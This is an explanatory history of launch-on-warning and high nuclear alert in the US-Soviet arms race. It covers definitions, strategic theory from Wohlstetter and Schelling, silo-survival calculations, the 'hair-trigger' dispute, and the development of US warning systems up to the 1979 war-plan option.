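# Launch on warning and hair-trigger nuclear alert in the superpower arms race

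## What is launch on warning, and how does it differ from being on high alert?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles because sensors indicate an enemy attack, before any enemy warhead has detonated. American officials were discussing it by the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building missiles that could reach the other country in about half an hour. A leader who waited for proof of an attack might lose many of those missiles on the ground, but one who fired on a false warning would start a nuclear war. The United States added a launch-on-warning option to its war plan in October 1979. Later administrations have kept it, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified government records.

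A missile is on high alert if it can be launched within minutes of an order. A country can keep missiles on high alert for decades without intending to launch them on a warning of attack.

### The weapons and the warning

Each superpower built three kinds of long-range nuclear force. One kind, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), is based on land, with many of them in fixed, hardened underground silos. A Soviet ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the American missile fields, according to *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress on where to put the MX, a new American ICBM.

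Submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or SLBMs, are carried on boats that are hard for an enemy to find and can fire from much closer to their targets. The same study estimated that they would take 5 to 10 minutes to reach coastal targets such as Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to reach the central United States. It assumed that the Soviet submarines near American coasts lacked the accuracy and the numbers to threaten the silos. They could still hit softer targets early, such as the command bunkers and communications nodes that a launch order would have to pass through.

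Bombers take hours to reach their targets and are easy to destroy on a runway. But unlike ballistic missiles, they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. This difference shaped American thinking from the start. In a 1960 paper that the National Security Archive has published, planners for the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would ever permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the word of a warning system alone. President Reagan's 1981 directive made a similar distinction. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning, but the United States was not "to rely on" irrevocably launching its forces on warning.

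A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent who has not yet used nuclear weapons, and retaliation is the response to such an attack. Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. In the 1960s, the chief targets of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, included about 600 Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Planners called these targets "time-urgent" because striking them would be of little use after their bombers and missiles had left. A disarming first strike, the extreme form of counterforce, is a surprise attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can retaliate.

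Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, while tactical warning is sensor evidence that the attack has begun. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, satellites in a well-equipped warning system would detect the heat of missile engines and could almost immediately count the launches, identify the missile types and roughly locate where they came from. Radars near the United States would detect the missiles perhaps 15 minutes after launch and predict much more accurately where the warheads would land. Detectors for nuclear explosions could confirm the attack once the first warhead had exploded, which could happen while the ICBMs were still in flight if submarines had also fired missiles.

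### Four moments at which to fire

A state that expects a nuclear attack can fire at four points. At each later point, it usually has firmer evidence and fewer weapons left to fire.

A nuclear-armed state can strike first, on strategic warning. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960, contained both pre-emptive and retaliatory options. A leader who chooses pre-emption acts on intelligence reports that the enemy is dispersing its forces or raising their readiness. These reports don't prove that an attack will come, because governments also disperse their forces when they are frightened, and the enemy could still change its mind.

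Under launch on warning, a leader fires on evidence that an attack is in progress, but all of that evidence comes from instruments. The 2001 edition of the National Security Archive's collection places the policy "just short of preemption". Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to Eisenhower, explained its attraction in 1959, saying that sensors could give enough notice to fire the missiles before the enemy destroyed them. The American safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, must both report the attack. Even accurate sensors might not show what the attacker wanted, and there would be no time to ask. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that early satellite data could not show whether the attacker had spared particular targets, which would be a clue to its aims.

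In a launch from under attack, the leader waits for the first nuclear explosions on home territory and fires while the rest of the attack is still arriving. Natural events are very unlikely to look like a nuclear explosion, so this evidence is hard to mistake, although an explosion does not by itself identify who sent the warhead. Waiting makes the launch technically harder, because missiles have to leave their silos while warheads are exploding nearby, and the order has to reach them through a command system already under fire. A state that waits would not necessarily lose its ICBMs, however. Warheads from submarines could land well before those aimed at the silos, so an American president might be able to confirm detonations and still have time to launch.

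The last choice is to ride out the attack and retaliate with what survives. The leader, or a successor, then has the damage as evidence of the attack and can take hours or days to decide how to respond. This deters an attacker only if enough weapons survive, along with someone authorized to order their use. Waiting generally gives the leader better information, but the Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that it was not clear a commander would have much better information shortly after a nuclear attack than before the warheads landed.

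### Two meanings of "launch under attack"

The phrase "launch under attack" can mean either of two of these choices, depending on who uses it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff added it to their dictionary of military terms around the time the option entered the SIOP. They defined it as carrying out the plan after tactical warning of a nuclear attack on the United States and "prior to first impact". By that definition it is the same as launch on warning, because the United States could launch before any bomb had gone off.

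Some Americans used the term "launch under attack" more strictly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became the best-known critic of rapid launch, told the National Security Archive about instructions that gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, called this delayed response launch under attack. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, wrote of launch under attack "assessment" because they wanted better information than a satellite alarm. They left open whether that information had to include confirmed detonations on American soil.

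Soviet planners used the first nuclear explosion on their territory to distinguish launch on warning from launch from under attack. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, defined three terms in handwritten notes translated by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). *Vstrechnyy udar*, or launch on warning, is a strike before the enemy's warheads land. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, or launch from under attack, can be ordered only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. *Otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after riding out the attack.

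Western writers have often translated the middle term as "launch on warning", which mistakenly turns a rule about waiting for explosions into one about acting on sensor data. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, an earlier text in English, lists the "launch-on-warning strike" as one of the main Soviet options, but a few lines later says that the Soviet Union would decide to use nuclear weapons only in response to the delivery of a nuclear strike against it. Khromov's definitions remove this contradiction. It is disputed whether Soviet commanders would have kept to those definitions, and Blair, for one, believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet practice.

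### Readiness, option and policy

Writers often confuse how quickly a missile can be launched, whether the war plan includes an option to launch on warning, and whether the state relies on using that option. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), a pamphlet opposing high alert, lists "day-to-day alert" and "launch under attack" status as military names for the same condition, with "hair-trigger alert" and "launch on warning" status as common synonyms. But "launch on warning" describes a president's possible decision to launch a missile, not its ordinary state, which is what "day-to-day alert" describes.

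The United States had missiles that could launch quickly before it had the option of launching on warning. In the autumn of 1962 the Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first complex of twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could launch in thirty seconds. Yet Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office. That account rests on a witness's later recollection, and other records suggest that McNamara may have been more ambivalent. Ruling out launch on warning would not have contradicted keeping missiles ready to launch quickly, since they could also be used for a pre-emptive strike or to hit time-urgent targets, whatever prompted the order.

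The Soviet case, if the accounts are right, shows the difference even more clearly. In the late 1970s American intelligence reported to President Carter that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes from its normal posture. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet planners had by then considered launch on warning and rejected it as their main strategy in favor of riding out an attack. He adds that in peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for the order but was not itself a launch order. So a missile could be mechanically ready to launch within minutes and still depend on the political leadership to make launch possible.

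Including launch on warning as an option in war plans is a further step, because it requires choosing targets, writing procedures and training crews. A state may prepare the option and hope never to use it. In a 1981 directive, Reagan sought to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do on receiving a warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* (2021) reports that Robert Scher, a defense official under President Obama, similarly argued for keeping the option because an enemy cannot count on destroying ICBMs that may have launched before its warheads arrive.

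The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished relying on launch under attack from the lesser step of preserving it as a possibility. Under a policy of reliance, the United States would have put the MX in silos that it expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy, and resolved to fire the missiles in time. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report by Congress's research service, described official policy instead as building forces that could absorb an attack and still retaliate effectively. Launch on warning is only an option for a state that would still have a retaliatory force it considers adequate if the launch order came too late or never came. A state that would not have such a force relies on launch on warning, whatever its spokesmen say.

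Practice can differ from declared policy. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, several years before the option entered the SIOP. He later argued that the command system would perform so poorly under attack that it was strongly biased toward early launch in fact, if not in policy. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) relays that argument and notes that American policy was not to rely on launch on warning. Both statements can be true, because a president may be formally free to wait while everything around him, including the checklists and the advice, prepares him to launch.

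### The dispute over "hair-trigger"

Critics of high alert have long described nuclear missiles as being on a "hair trigger", like a gun that fires at the slightest touch, and officials have long objected to the phrase. The dispute became public at the United Nations in October 2007, after New Zealand showed other governments a draft resolution on lowering the readiness of nuclear weapons. Christina Rocca, the American representative, replied that the United States would have to put its weapons on hair-trigger alert before it could take them off. Arms Control Wonk's *Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes her as saying that American weapons "are not and have never been" on such alert and that the country's forces gave the president "maximum decision time".

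Blair (2007), in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, called her speech highly inaccurate. He argued that both countries had geared their warning and command systems to fire en masse before enemy missiles arrived, that much of the decision process was "quasi-automatic", and that the result amounted to "going to war by checklist". In the passage that Lewis quotes, he used "a hair-trigger quality" to describe the system as a whole, not literally loose triggers.

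Defenders of alert forces point to safeguards. In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Deaile and Mauroni (2015) object that the phrase "hair-trigger alert" suggests a launch officer with a red button, when only the president can order the release of a nuclear weapon and at least two people must act together to carry out the order. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting* (Aftergood, 2012), conceded that parts of the force could fire rapidly once the president authorized it, but added that the missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, said that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing". The Heritage Foundation repeats his comparison to a car parked in a driveway, which would also be on hair-trigger alert if the term applied to the missiles.

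Much of this concerns launches that the president did not order. Codes, two-person rules and ocean targeting guard against those, though Blair thought them inadequate. His main concern was that the president might order a launch through every proper step because of a false warning, which these safeguards do nothing to prevent. Gronlund (2015), in *U.S. Plays Word Games in Statement about Alert Level of Nuclear Weapons*, made the related objection that rejecting the phrase implies that the missiles are not on high alert, when the United States can launch hundreds of nuclear weapons in minutes.

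New Zealand replaced "hair-trigger" with "high alert status" in the final draft of its resolution. The United States still opposed it, and Rocca declared that the country "does not rely on launch-on-warning". The resolution was about readiness, not the policy Rocca denied, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Alert Status Debated* notes that it had not specifically said the United States relied on launch on warning.

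Two of the defenders, Deaile and Mauroni, answer Blair directly by arguing that nothing obliges a president to fire within minutes, and that a president who doubts the warning can wait for clear evidence. They are right about the president's authority, but whether a president would wait depends on how many weapons would survive the delay and whether an order could still reach them.

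## Why did fear of a disarming first strike lead to faster launch?

In 1962 McNamara thought enough American missiles would survive an attack for a president to wait before launching. He rejected an Air Force plan for early-warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. By the 1970s American planners expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy most of those silos. Most remedies were slow or expensive, and a treaty ruled out another, but launching the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived required no new silos or submarines. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, wrote in a report that the National Security Archive has published that Soviet accuracy would be unimportant "because the Minuteman silos will be empty".

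American planners also had offensive reasons for wanting speed, and the armed services had interests of their own.

### The ability to strike second

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, that a state deters an attack only with the weapons that would survive it. It therefore needs what he called a capability to "strike second". Many Western writers in the 1950s believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war irrational because each side could destroy the other, but Wohlstetter thought they were counting the wrong weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters,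 the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

Survival was only one of six hurdles he set for a retaliatory force. The force also had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime and, after an attack, to receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy targets that might be sheltered. A weapon that did well at one hurdle could fail at another. Submarines would be hard to find, for example, but an attacker might jam their communications or destroy the centers that sent their orders.

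Wohlstetter compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunmen in a Western. If each could destroy the other's weapons by firing first, neither could safely wait. He wrote that greater alertness would not be enough to protect American bombers, because the Soviet Union would learn to attack with almost no warning. Instead of faster launch, he wanted forces that could survive an attack, which he thought would also give both sides more reason to guard against an accidental war.

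### Reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked whether fear alone could start a war that neither side wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

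Schelling modeled this as a game between two states. Peace is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each state also faces a probability *P* that the other will attack even though it would do better not to, perhaps through irrationality or by mistake.

For a state that expects its opponent to choose peace, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is therefore better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, the state should wait unless the chance of an unreasonable attack is above one half. If *h* is 0.9, it should attack if that chance is above one in ten. Protecting weapons makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, which lowers the attacker's expected gain, so waiting remains the better choice for both sides at a higher *P*.

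In this game, repeated rounds of "he thinks we think" don't gradually add to the danger, although Schelling had expected them to. If both players know the two values of *P* and both values are below the limit, neither has a reason to attack, and the danger stays at its starting level. If either value is above the limit, both are certain to attack at once.

A gradual spiral of fear appears if the players shoot out of nervousness, or if a government decides by a vote that depends partly on chance. Schelling found that one can also arise between two calculating players if their warning systems are imperfect. Each side must decide how much evidence it requires before treating a signal as an attack. If it requires less, it will miss fewer real attacks but is more likely to launch in response to a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. A state that becomes more afraid of surprise attack will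 usually require less evidence. This makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which then has reason to lower its own standard. Both would be safer if they agreed to require more evidence, but neither can see the other's instructions for reading its warning screens.

Schelling's model is theoretical and doesn't show that any government set its warning standards this way. He also noted that if the opponent's warning improves at the same time, a mistaken attack would have worse consequences, so a state may demand more evidence before attacking. Still, his result explains how launch on warning can make two cautious governments dangerous to each other. Much like Wohlstetter, he concluded that forces able to survive an attack would remove most of the temptation to strike first, and therefore much of the need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

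### How many silos would survive?

Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos. Each warhead has a 0.8 chance of arriving and exploding and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of destroying its silo. Its overall chance of destroying the silo is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the two shots are independent, a silo survives both with probability (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, so about 360 silos remain. If the chance that an exploding warhead destroys its silo is 0.9 instead of 0.5, each warhead's overall chance rises to 0.72. The probability of surviving both then falls to (1 − 0.72)², and only about 78 silos remain.

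Accuracy is the main way to get from 0.5 to 0.9. Engineers measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. If *r* is the distance at which an explosion destroys the silo, a standard approximation for the chance of destroying it is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²).

When CEP equals *r*, the chance is 0.5. Cutting CEP by about 45 percent raises it to 0.9. An attacker could get the same result with a bigger bomb, but it would have to be about six times as powerful, because *r* grows roughly as the cube root of explosive power.

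In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a secret 1975 report for the Air Force, RAND analysts Builder, Kephart and Laupa reached the same view of the real missiles, calling accuracy the dominant variable. Estimates of the CEP of current Soviet ICBMs ranged from 6,000 feet down to 1,500 feet, and some analysts projected 600 feet for the missiles then entering service. With a CEP of 1,000 feet or less, the hardness of American silos would matter relatively little.

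Accuracy made each warhead more dangerous, and multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) gave the attacker more warheads by letting one missile carry several and send each to a different target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to aim two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and would use up more missiles than it destroyed. With eight warheads per missile, it would need 250 and could keep the rest in reserve. MIRVs also made each silo a more valuable target. A Minuteman III carried three warheads, so two Soviet warheads might destroy three American ones.

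The simple calculation probably overstates the attacker's chances, because the two shots would not be independent. The first explosion can destroy or deflect the warhead behind it, an effect known as fratricide. According to Builder and colleagues, two warheads aimed at one silo had to arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds apart, yet all the warheads falling on neighboring silos had to arrive within the same 10 to 18 seconds. Specialists generally agreed that three warheads per silo could not meet this timetable, but they still disagreed about whether two could.

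An attacker could avoid the problem by treating the second warhead as a spare, useful only if the first failed to arrive or explode. In the example above, that would leave about 520 silos intact instead of 360, or 136 instead of 78.

Even an inaccurate attack could pressure a president to use the surviving missiles soon. Builder and colleagues calculated that 1,000 reliable warheads with a CEP of 3,500 feet would leave about 840 Minuteman silos intact but wreck most of the generators that powered them. Batteries would keep those silos running for less than a day. After that, only about 125 silos would still work, and fewer than 60 would work within a month.

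### Other ways to save the missiles

The Air Force was already strengthening its silos. The earliest Minuteman silos could withstand a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, and by the end of the 1970s all of them were meant to withstand at least 1,000. Shock-absorbing canisters for the missiles might have doubled their resistance. But Schelling had foreseen that concrete would become nearly useless or ruinously expensive against a sufficiently accurate missile. Building more bases also favored the attacker on cost. Wohlstetter estimated that a $16 million Soviet missile could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron costing half a billion dollars, and that even after allowing for misses the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

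Missile defense looked more promising in theory. Interceptors around the silos would force the attacker to send repeated waves of warheads through the dust and debris of its own explosions. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ruled out such a defense for the Minuteman force, although either side could withdraw on six months' notice. Some opponents of missile defense, including Senator Albert Gore Sr. in 1969, had already proposed launch on warning as a substitute. The Nixon White House wanted that year to discredit the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible".

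Mobile missiles could escape accurate warheads by changing location, but it was hard to decide where to put them. Wohlstetter warned that driving nuclear missiles around on trucks would cause accidents and political trouble, and in 1981 Congress was still weighing where to base the MX.

Submarines could survive a first strike better than anything on land. Schelling even hoped that both sides would have enough of them and that neither would learn to find the other's. But communicating with submarines was difficult, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate committee in 1974 that a submarine would reveal its position by firing one or two missiles. This risk made submarines awkward for the small, controlled strikes he wanted as an option.

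Arms limits could reduce or increase the danger of a disarming first strike, depending on what they limited. Schelling considered a case where a defender needs 100 surviving missiles and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave the defender with fewer than 100, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the defender starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. A high ceiling on missiles could therefore be safer than a low one. But the example assumes one warhead per missile. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement capped the number of missiles but let both sides improve accuracy and add multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs).

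In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense and a member of the American SALT delegation, worried that the Soviet Union would put MIRVs on its heavy ICBM, the SS-9, even with an agreement in place. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, he told a State Department colleague that the United States would then have three alternatives: build a first-strike capability of its own, adopt a launch-on-warning doctrine, or abandon land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He considered launch on warning contrary to American policy and "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought Washington could "be forced" into it if the destruction of the Minuteman force came to seem even theoretically possible.

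Nitze was partly right. In the late 1970s a Pentagon review of targeting recommended a launch-under-attack option, which it called "an interim measure" and no substitute for making the ICBMs less vulnerable. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told officials to begin carrying out some of the review's recommendations promptly, and the option entered the war plan in 1979. But the government had added the option without adopting the doctrine Nitze feared. It also kept its submarines and continued to look for a safer way to base its ICBMs.

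### Fear, offensive planning and service interests

Vulnerable silos can't be the whole explanation, because the first Minutemen were already quick to launch in 1962, when McNamara still trusted hardened silos. Speed also made the missiles useful for attacking "time-urgent" targets such as Soviet bombers and missiles. The Air Force wanted 1,200 Minutemen for these attacks, but McNamara settled on 1,000. MIRVs appealed to American planners because they would let the same number of missiles strike more Soviet targets. Minuteman became vulnerable when the Soviet Union later acquired MIRVs too.

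The National Security Archive goes further and concludes that both launch on warning and launch under attack were meant to destroy time-urgent targets soon enough. That is harder to accept as a full explanation, because many of those targets are gone by the time a satellite detects an attack. William Odom, a White House aide who opposed the new option in 1979, complained that it was aimed at "empty Soviet silos". A planner who cared only about catching Soviet missiles on the ground would prefer to strike first. But bombers, command posts and reserve missiles might still be there, so launching on warning had some offensive value.

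The fear rested on forecasts. At a White House meeting around 1971, the Defense Department expected Minuteman to be vulnerable by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies saw no problem until later in the decade at the earliest. Both accepted that the Soviet Union could eventually threaten the missiles. Podvig argued in 2008 that the Soviet build-up was not meant to gain a first-strike capability. If he was right, American planners misread Soviet aims, but the misreading could still have shaped their decisions. A planner who sees the other side's warheads becoming more accurate will want a precaution even if he doesn't expect an attack.

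Some government officials were less afraid of a disarming first strike. In 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that Soviet leaders would find such an attack extremely difficult to carry out, and that American submarines and bombers could retaliate anyway. RAND's analysts also thought the fear was exaggerated.

Their objection makes it harder to argue that fear drove faster launch, because losing the silos should have mattered less if the submarines were safe and could destroy Soviet cities. The silos mattered largely because planners wanted ICBMs for jobs that submarines did less well, including prompt attacks on military targets and limited strikes. Schlesinger warned that a side which lost its means of "flexible and controlled responses" might be open to coercion. A government content to threaten cities from the sea could have let the silos become vulnerable, or closed them.

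Closing the ICBM silos would also have meant the Air Force lost its missiles. In the early 1970s, officers and other contributors to the Navy's professional journal argued for moving the deterrent to sea. One wrote that ICBMs had made each superpower's territory "an irresistible magnet" for the other's strategic weapons. Builder and colleagues, writing for the Air Force, saw little future for ICBMs as just one of three ways to do the same job, and looked for special roles that would justify them, including counterforce.

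The Air Force had already used arguments about vulnerability and warning to support its programs. When Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's essay, its editor endorsed his thesis but opposed funding conventional forces at the expense of the strategic deterrent. General Bernard Schriever reportedly used launch on warning to justify the satellites that McNamara rejected.

But the Air Force could not add launch on warning to the war plan on its own. In 1968, Strategic Air Command's planners considered it the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, but "politically unacceptable". It became acceptable about a decade later, under a civilian Secretary of Defense, after warning satellites had entered service and officials had spent years worrying about the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles.

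Fear of a disarming strike therefore explains when the government adopted the option to launch on warning, and it is the reason officials gave for wanting it. Offensive planning explains why the missiles were already fast and, in large part, why officials considered them indispensable. The evidence that service interests played a role is more circumstantial. Those interests help explain who pressed for ICBMs and warning satellites, but the Air Force had wanted both for years before the government adopted the option.

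## How did the United States acquire the option to launch on warning?

The United States gained the option to launch on warning gradually rather than through a single decision. Over about twenty years, the government acquired long-range radars, quick-firing missiles and infrared satellites, each at least partly for other purposes. If Bruce Blair's memory is right, missile crews had been practicing launch on warning for about seven years when the option entered the war plan in October 1979. President Carter's directive calling for such an option came nine months later.

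### Fifteen minutes of warning

The idea appeared in government papers before the equipment existed. In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for an agreed procedure for consulting him before any nuclear retaliation, and Robert Fearey, a State Department official, worked out when a president would have time to do so. Fearey thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch if sensors detected a Soviet attack before it landed. The National Security Archive reads his memo as a sign that even civilian officials took launch on warning for granted in the missile age.

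Jerome Wiesner briefed President Eisenhower on 3 June 1959. He saw value in infrared sensors that could detect Soviet missiles as they rose, but did not endorse the Air Force's plan to carry them on the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS), a set of satellites in polar orbit. Eisenhower's science advisers doubted that MIDAS could overcome its technical problems and were more interested in putting the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

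Radar was ready first. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had stations at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales Moor in England. The Secretary of Defense gave it initial approval in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Thule began operating on 30 September 1960. These dates come from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a once-secret history written for the Defense Department. The radars could detect a missile up to about 3,000 miles away, which gave close to 15 minutes of warning. They also provided a rough count of the warheads and estimated where and when they would land.

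Fifteen minutes of warning gave bombers enough time to take off. In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept half of its B-52s on ground alert and could launch the entire alert force in as little as 11 minutes. Under a procedure called Positive Control, which Eisenhower approved in 1958, the bombers could fly to holding points in the Arctic and wait for an order to attack or return. Missile crews could use the warning to advance their countdowns, but they could not recall a missile after launch.

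The National Security Council's planners raised this problem in July 1960, before Thule was running. They asked whether the United States should revise its doctrine on responding to warning as it came to depend on missiles it could not recall. They doubted that BMEWS or its successors could provide early warning with high confidence, and they called it "essential" to avoid launching such missiles on a false warning. They wanted a reliable bomb alarm that would report actual hits. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, the first edition of the National Security Archive's collection, concludes that the planners tacitly favored holding the missiles until sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions.

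The Air Force was already installing a bomb alarm. It placed three optical sensors within 11 miles of each monitored site and linked them by telegraph line to control centers. The first version covered 97 sites in the United States, plus the radars at Thule and Clear. But the system later had outages and false alarms, and it ran on the public power supply, which might not have lasted long in a nuclear war.

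In 1961 Senator John Stennis asked McNamara whether 15 minutes would be enough to pass on a warning, give the order and launch before the enemy's weapons landed. McNamara replied in November that there would be time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send out the order. Strategic Air Command could then launch all its alert bombers, all its Atlas E missiles and a third of its Atlas Ds.

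In theory, this was already a capability to launch on warning, but Burr doubts that it would have worked. The first ICBMs burned liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to launch, which was as long as the warning time. An Atlas that was not already fueled and on alert would probably have been hit before it could launch.

### McNamara's position

McNamara's letter to Stennis seems at first to conflict with his reported vow never to launch on warning. He reportedly made the vow to General Bernard Schriever, who ran the command that developed the Air Force's new weapons and had used launch on warning to justify MIDAS. A witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" and said he would keep the vow "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs". The story comes from an interview with Jack Ruina, cited in the historian Jeffrey Richelson's book on warning satellites. If Schriever ever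 made his case in writing, the document has not been found.

The two statements are compatible. Stennis had asked whether a launch within 15 minutes was possible, while Schriever wanted to buy satellites for that purpose. The remark about 10,000 missiles also suggests that McNamara preferred to have so many missiles that enough would survive an attack.

He ruled against the MIDAS satellites in August 1962 because he trusted hardened silos and thought the satellites cost too much and duplicated other warning systems. Schriever urged the Secretary of the Air Force to get the decision reversed, but it took several years to convince senior officials that the satellites could work.

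McNamara had reportedly sworn never to launch on warning, and he still objected to the idea long after he left the Pentagon. But his department was willing to use the possibility to frighten the Soviet Union. In 1967 his aide Alain Enthoven argued against Air Force claims that American forces were too weak to deter an attack. He listed "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that Soviet leaders had to worry about, which helped justify McNamara's refusal to buy more weapons.

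### Minuteman and the fear of being pinned down

Minuteman missiles burned solid fuel, so crews did not have to load propellant before firing. This removed the delay that had made McNamara's assurance to Stennis doubtful. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of the Air Force Eugene Zuckert promised Kennedy twenty missiles that could launch in thirty seconds. The first were entering silos near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Zuckert wrote that, for the moment, "unusual safety conditions" meant that launching any of them would take hours.

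According to the National Security Archive, Zuckert was wrong about the safety conditions, and the missiles could have been launched immediately. The Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that Air Force and contractor personnel at the site had apparently improvised their own safety procedures.

The Air Force then organized the missiles in squadrons of fifty. Each squadron had five underground launch control centers, any two of which could fire all fifty missiles.

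Yet officials in the early 1960s expected Minuteman to make warning less important. According to Wainstein and colleagues, they apparently regarded the bombers' 15-minute alert as a stopgap until they had rebuilt the force around Minuteman and the Polaris submarine missile, both of which could survive an attack. Minuteman made launch on warning practical, but McNamara had a reason to do without that option as long as he trusted the silos to protect the missiles.

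Strategic Air Command's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would fire missiles at the Minuteman fields and explode the warheads in the air above them. The silos might survive, but the American missiles could not safely fly out through the explosions. The inaccuracy of Soviet submarine missiles would not have prevented such an attack.

In 1968, the planners judged "fire on warning" the best military answer to this submarine attack. They probably thought it politically unacceptable because it would have weakened the president's control over the decision. They expected the political objections to fade as warning systems improved and the procedures for getting a decision from the president became "streamlined". Their own command would also have to shorten the missiles' reaction time and revise safety rules and crew checklists.

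The warning systems available in 1968 were poorly suited to this purpose. The Air Force had not designed BMEWS to detect missiles from submarines off the American coast. It was modifying eight air-defense radars as a stopgap, but these gave only three to seven minutes of warning and did not become fully operational until 1971. The planners were therefore proposing to launch on warning of the attack they were least likely to detect in time. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas later suggested making Minuteman more resistant to radiation, which would have countered a pindown attack without requiring faster decisions.

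### The satellites

Before the satellites were ready, the Air Force tried to detect missiles soon after launch with an over-the-horizon system. It sent radio signals across the Soviet Union and China by bouncing them between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. A rising missile disturbed the signals. In 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM tests, and it became operational in 1968. But Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, wrote in 1969 that half of its initial launch reports were false. He thought the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year.

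That satellite belonged to the Defense Support Program, which grew out of MIDAS after more than a decade of expensive and often discouraging development. The first operational one reached orbit in 1971. By detecting missiles within minutes of launch, it extended the warning of an ICBM attack over the North Pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. It could also detect missiles launched from submarines, and it gave the president a second kind of sensor to check the radars against.

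Wainstein and colleagues found that officials in the 1960s wanted the satellites mainly to help a president choose how to respond to an attack, and less for the extra minutes of warning. The war plan offered him several choices, including whether to strike only Soviet nuclear forces or other military targets and cities as well. Exercises had shown that with the existing sensors he would know little more than that some number of warheads was on its way. Officials hoped that satellites would show where an attack came from, how large it was and what it was aimed at. The same data also made launch on warning look more practical.

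In 1970, after the satellites had passed their first tests, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which was reviewing the Pentagon's organization, still thought that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way without confirmation of nuclear explosions.

### Drills without a declared policy

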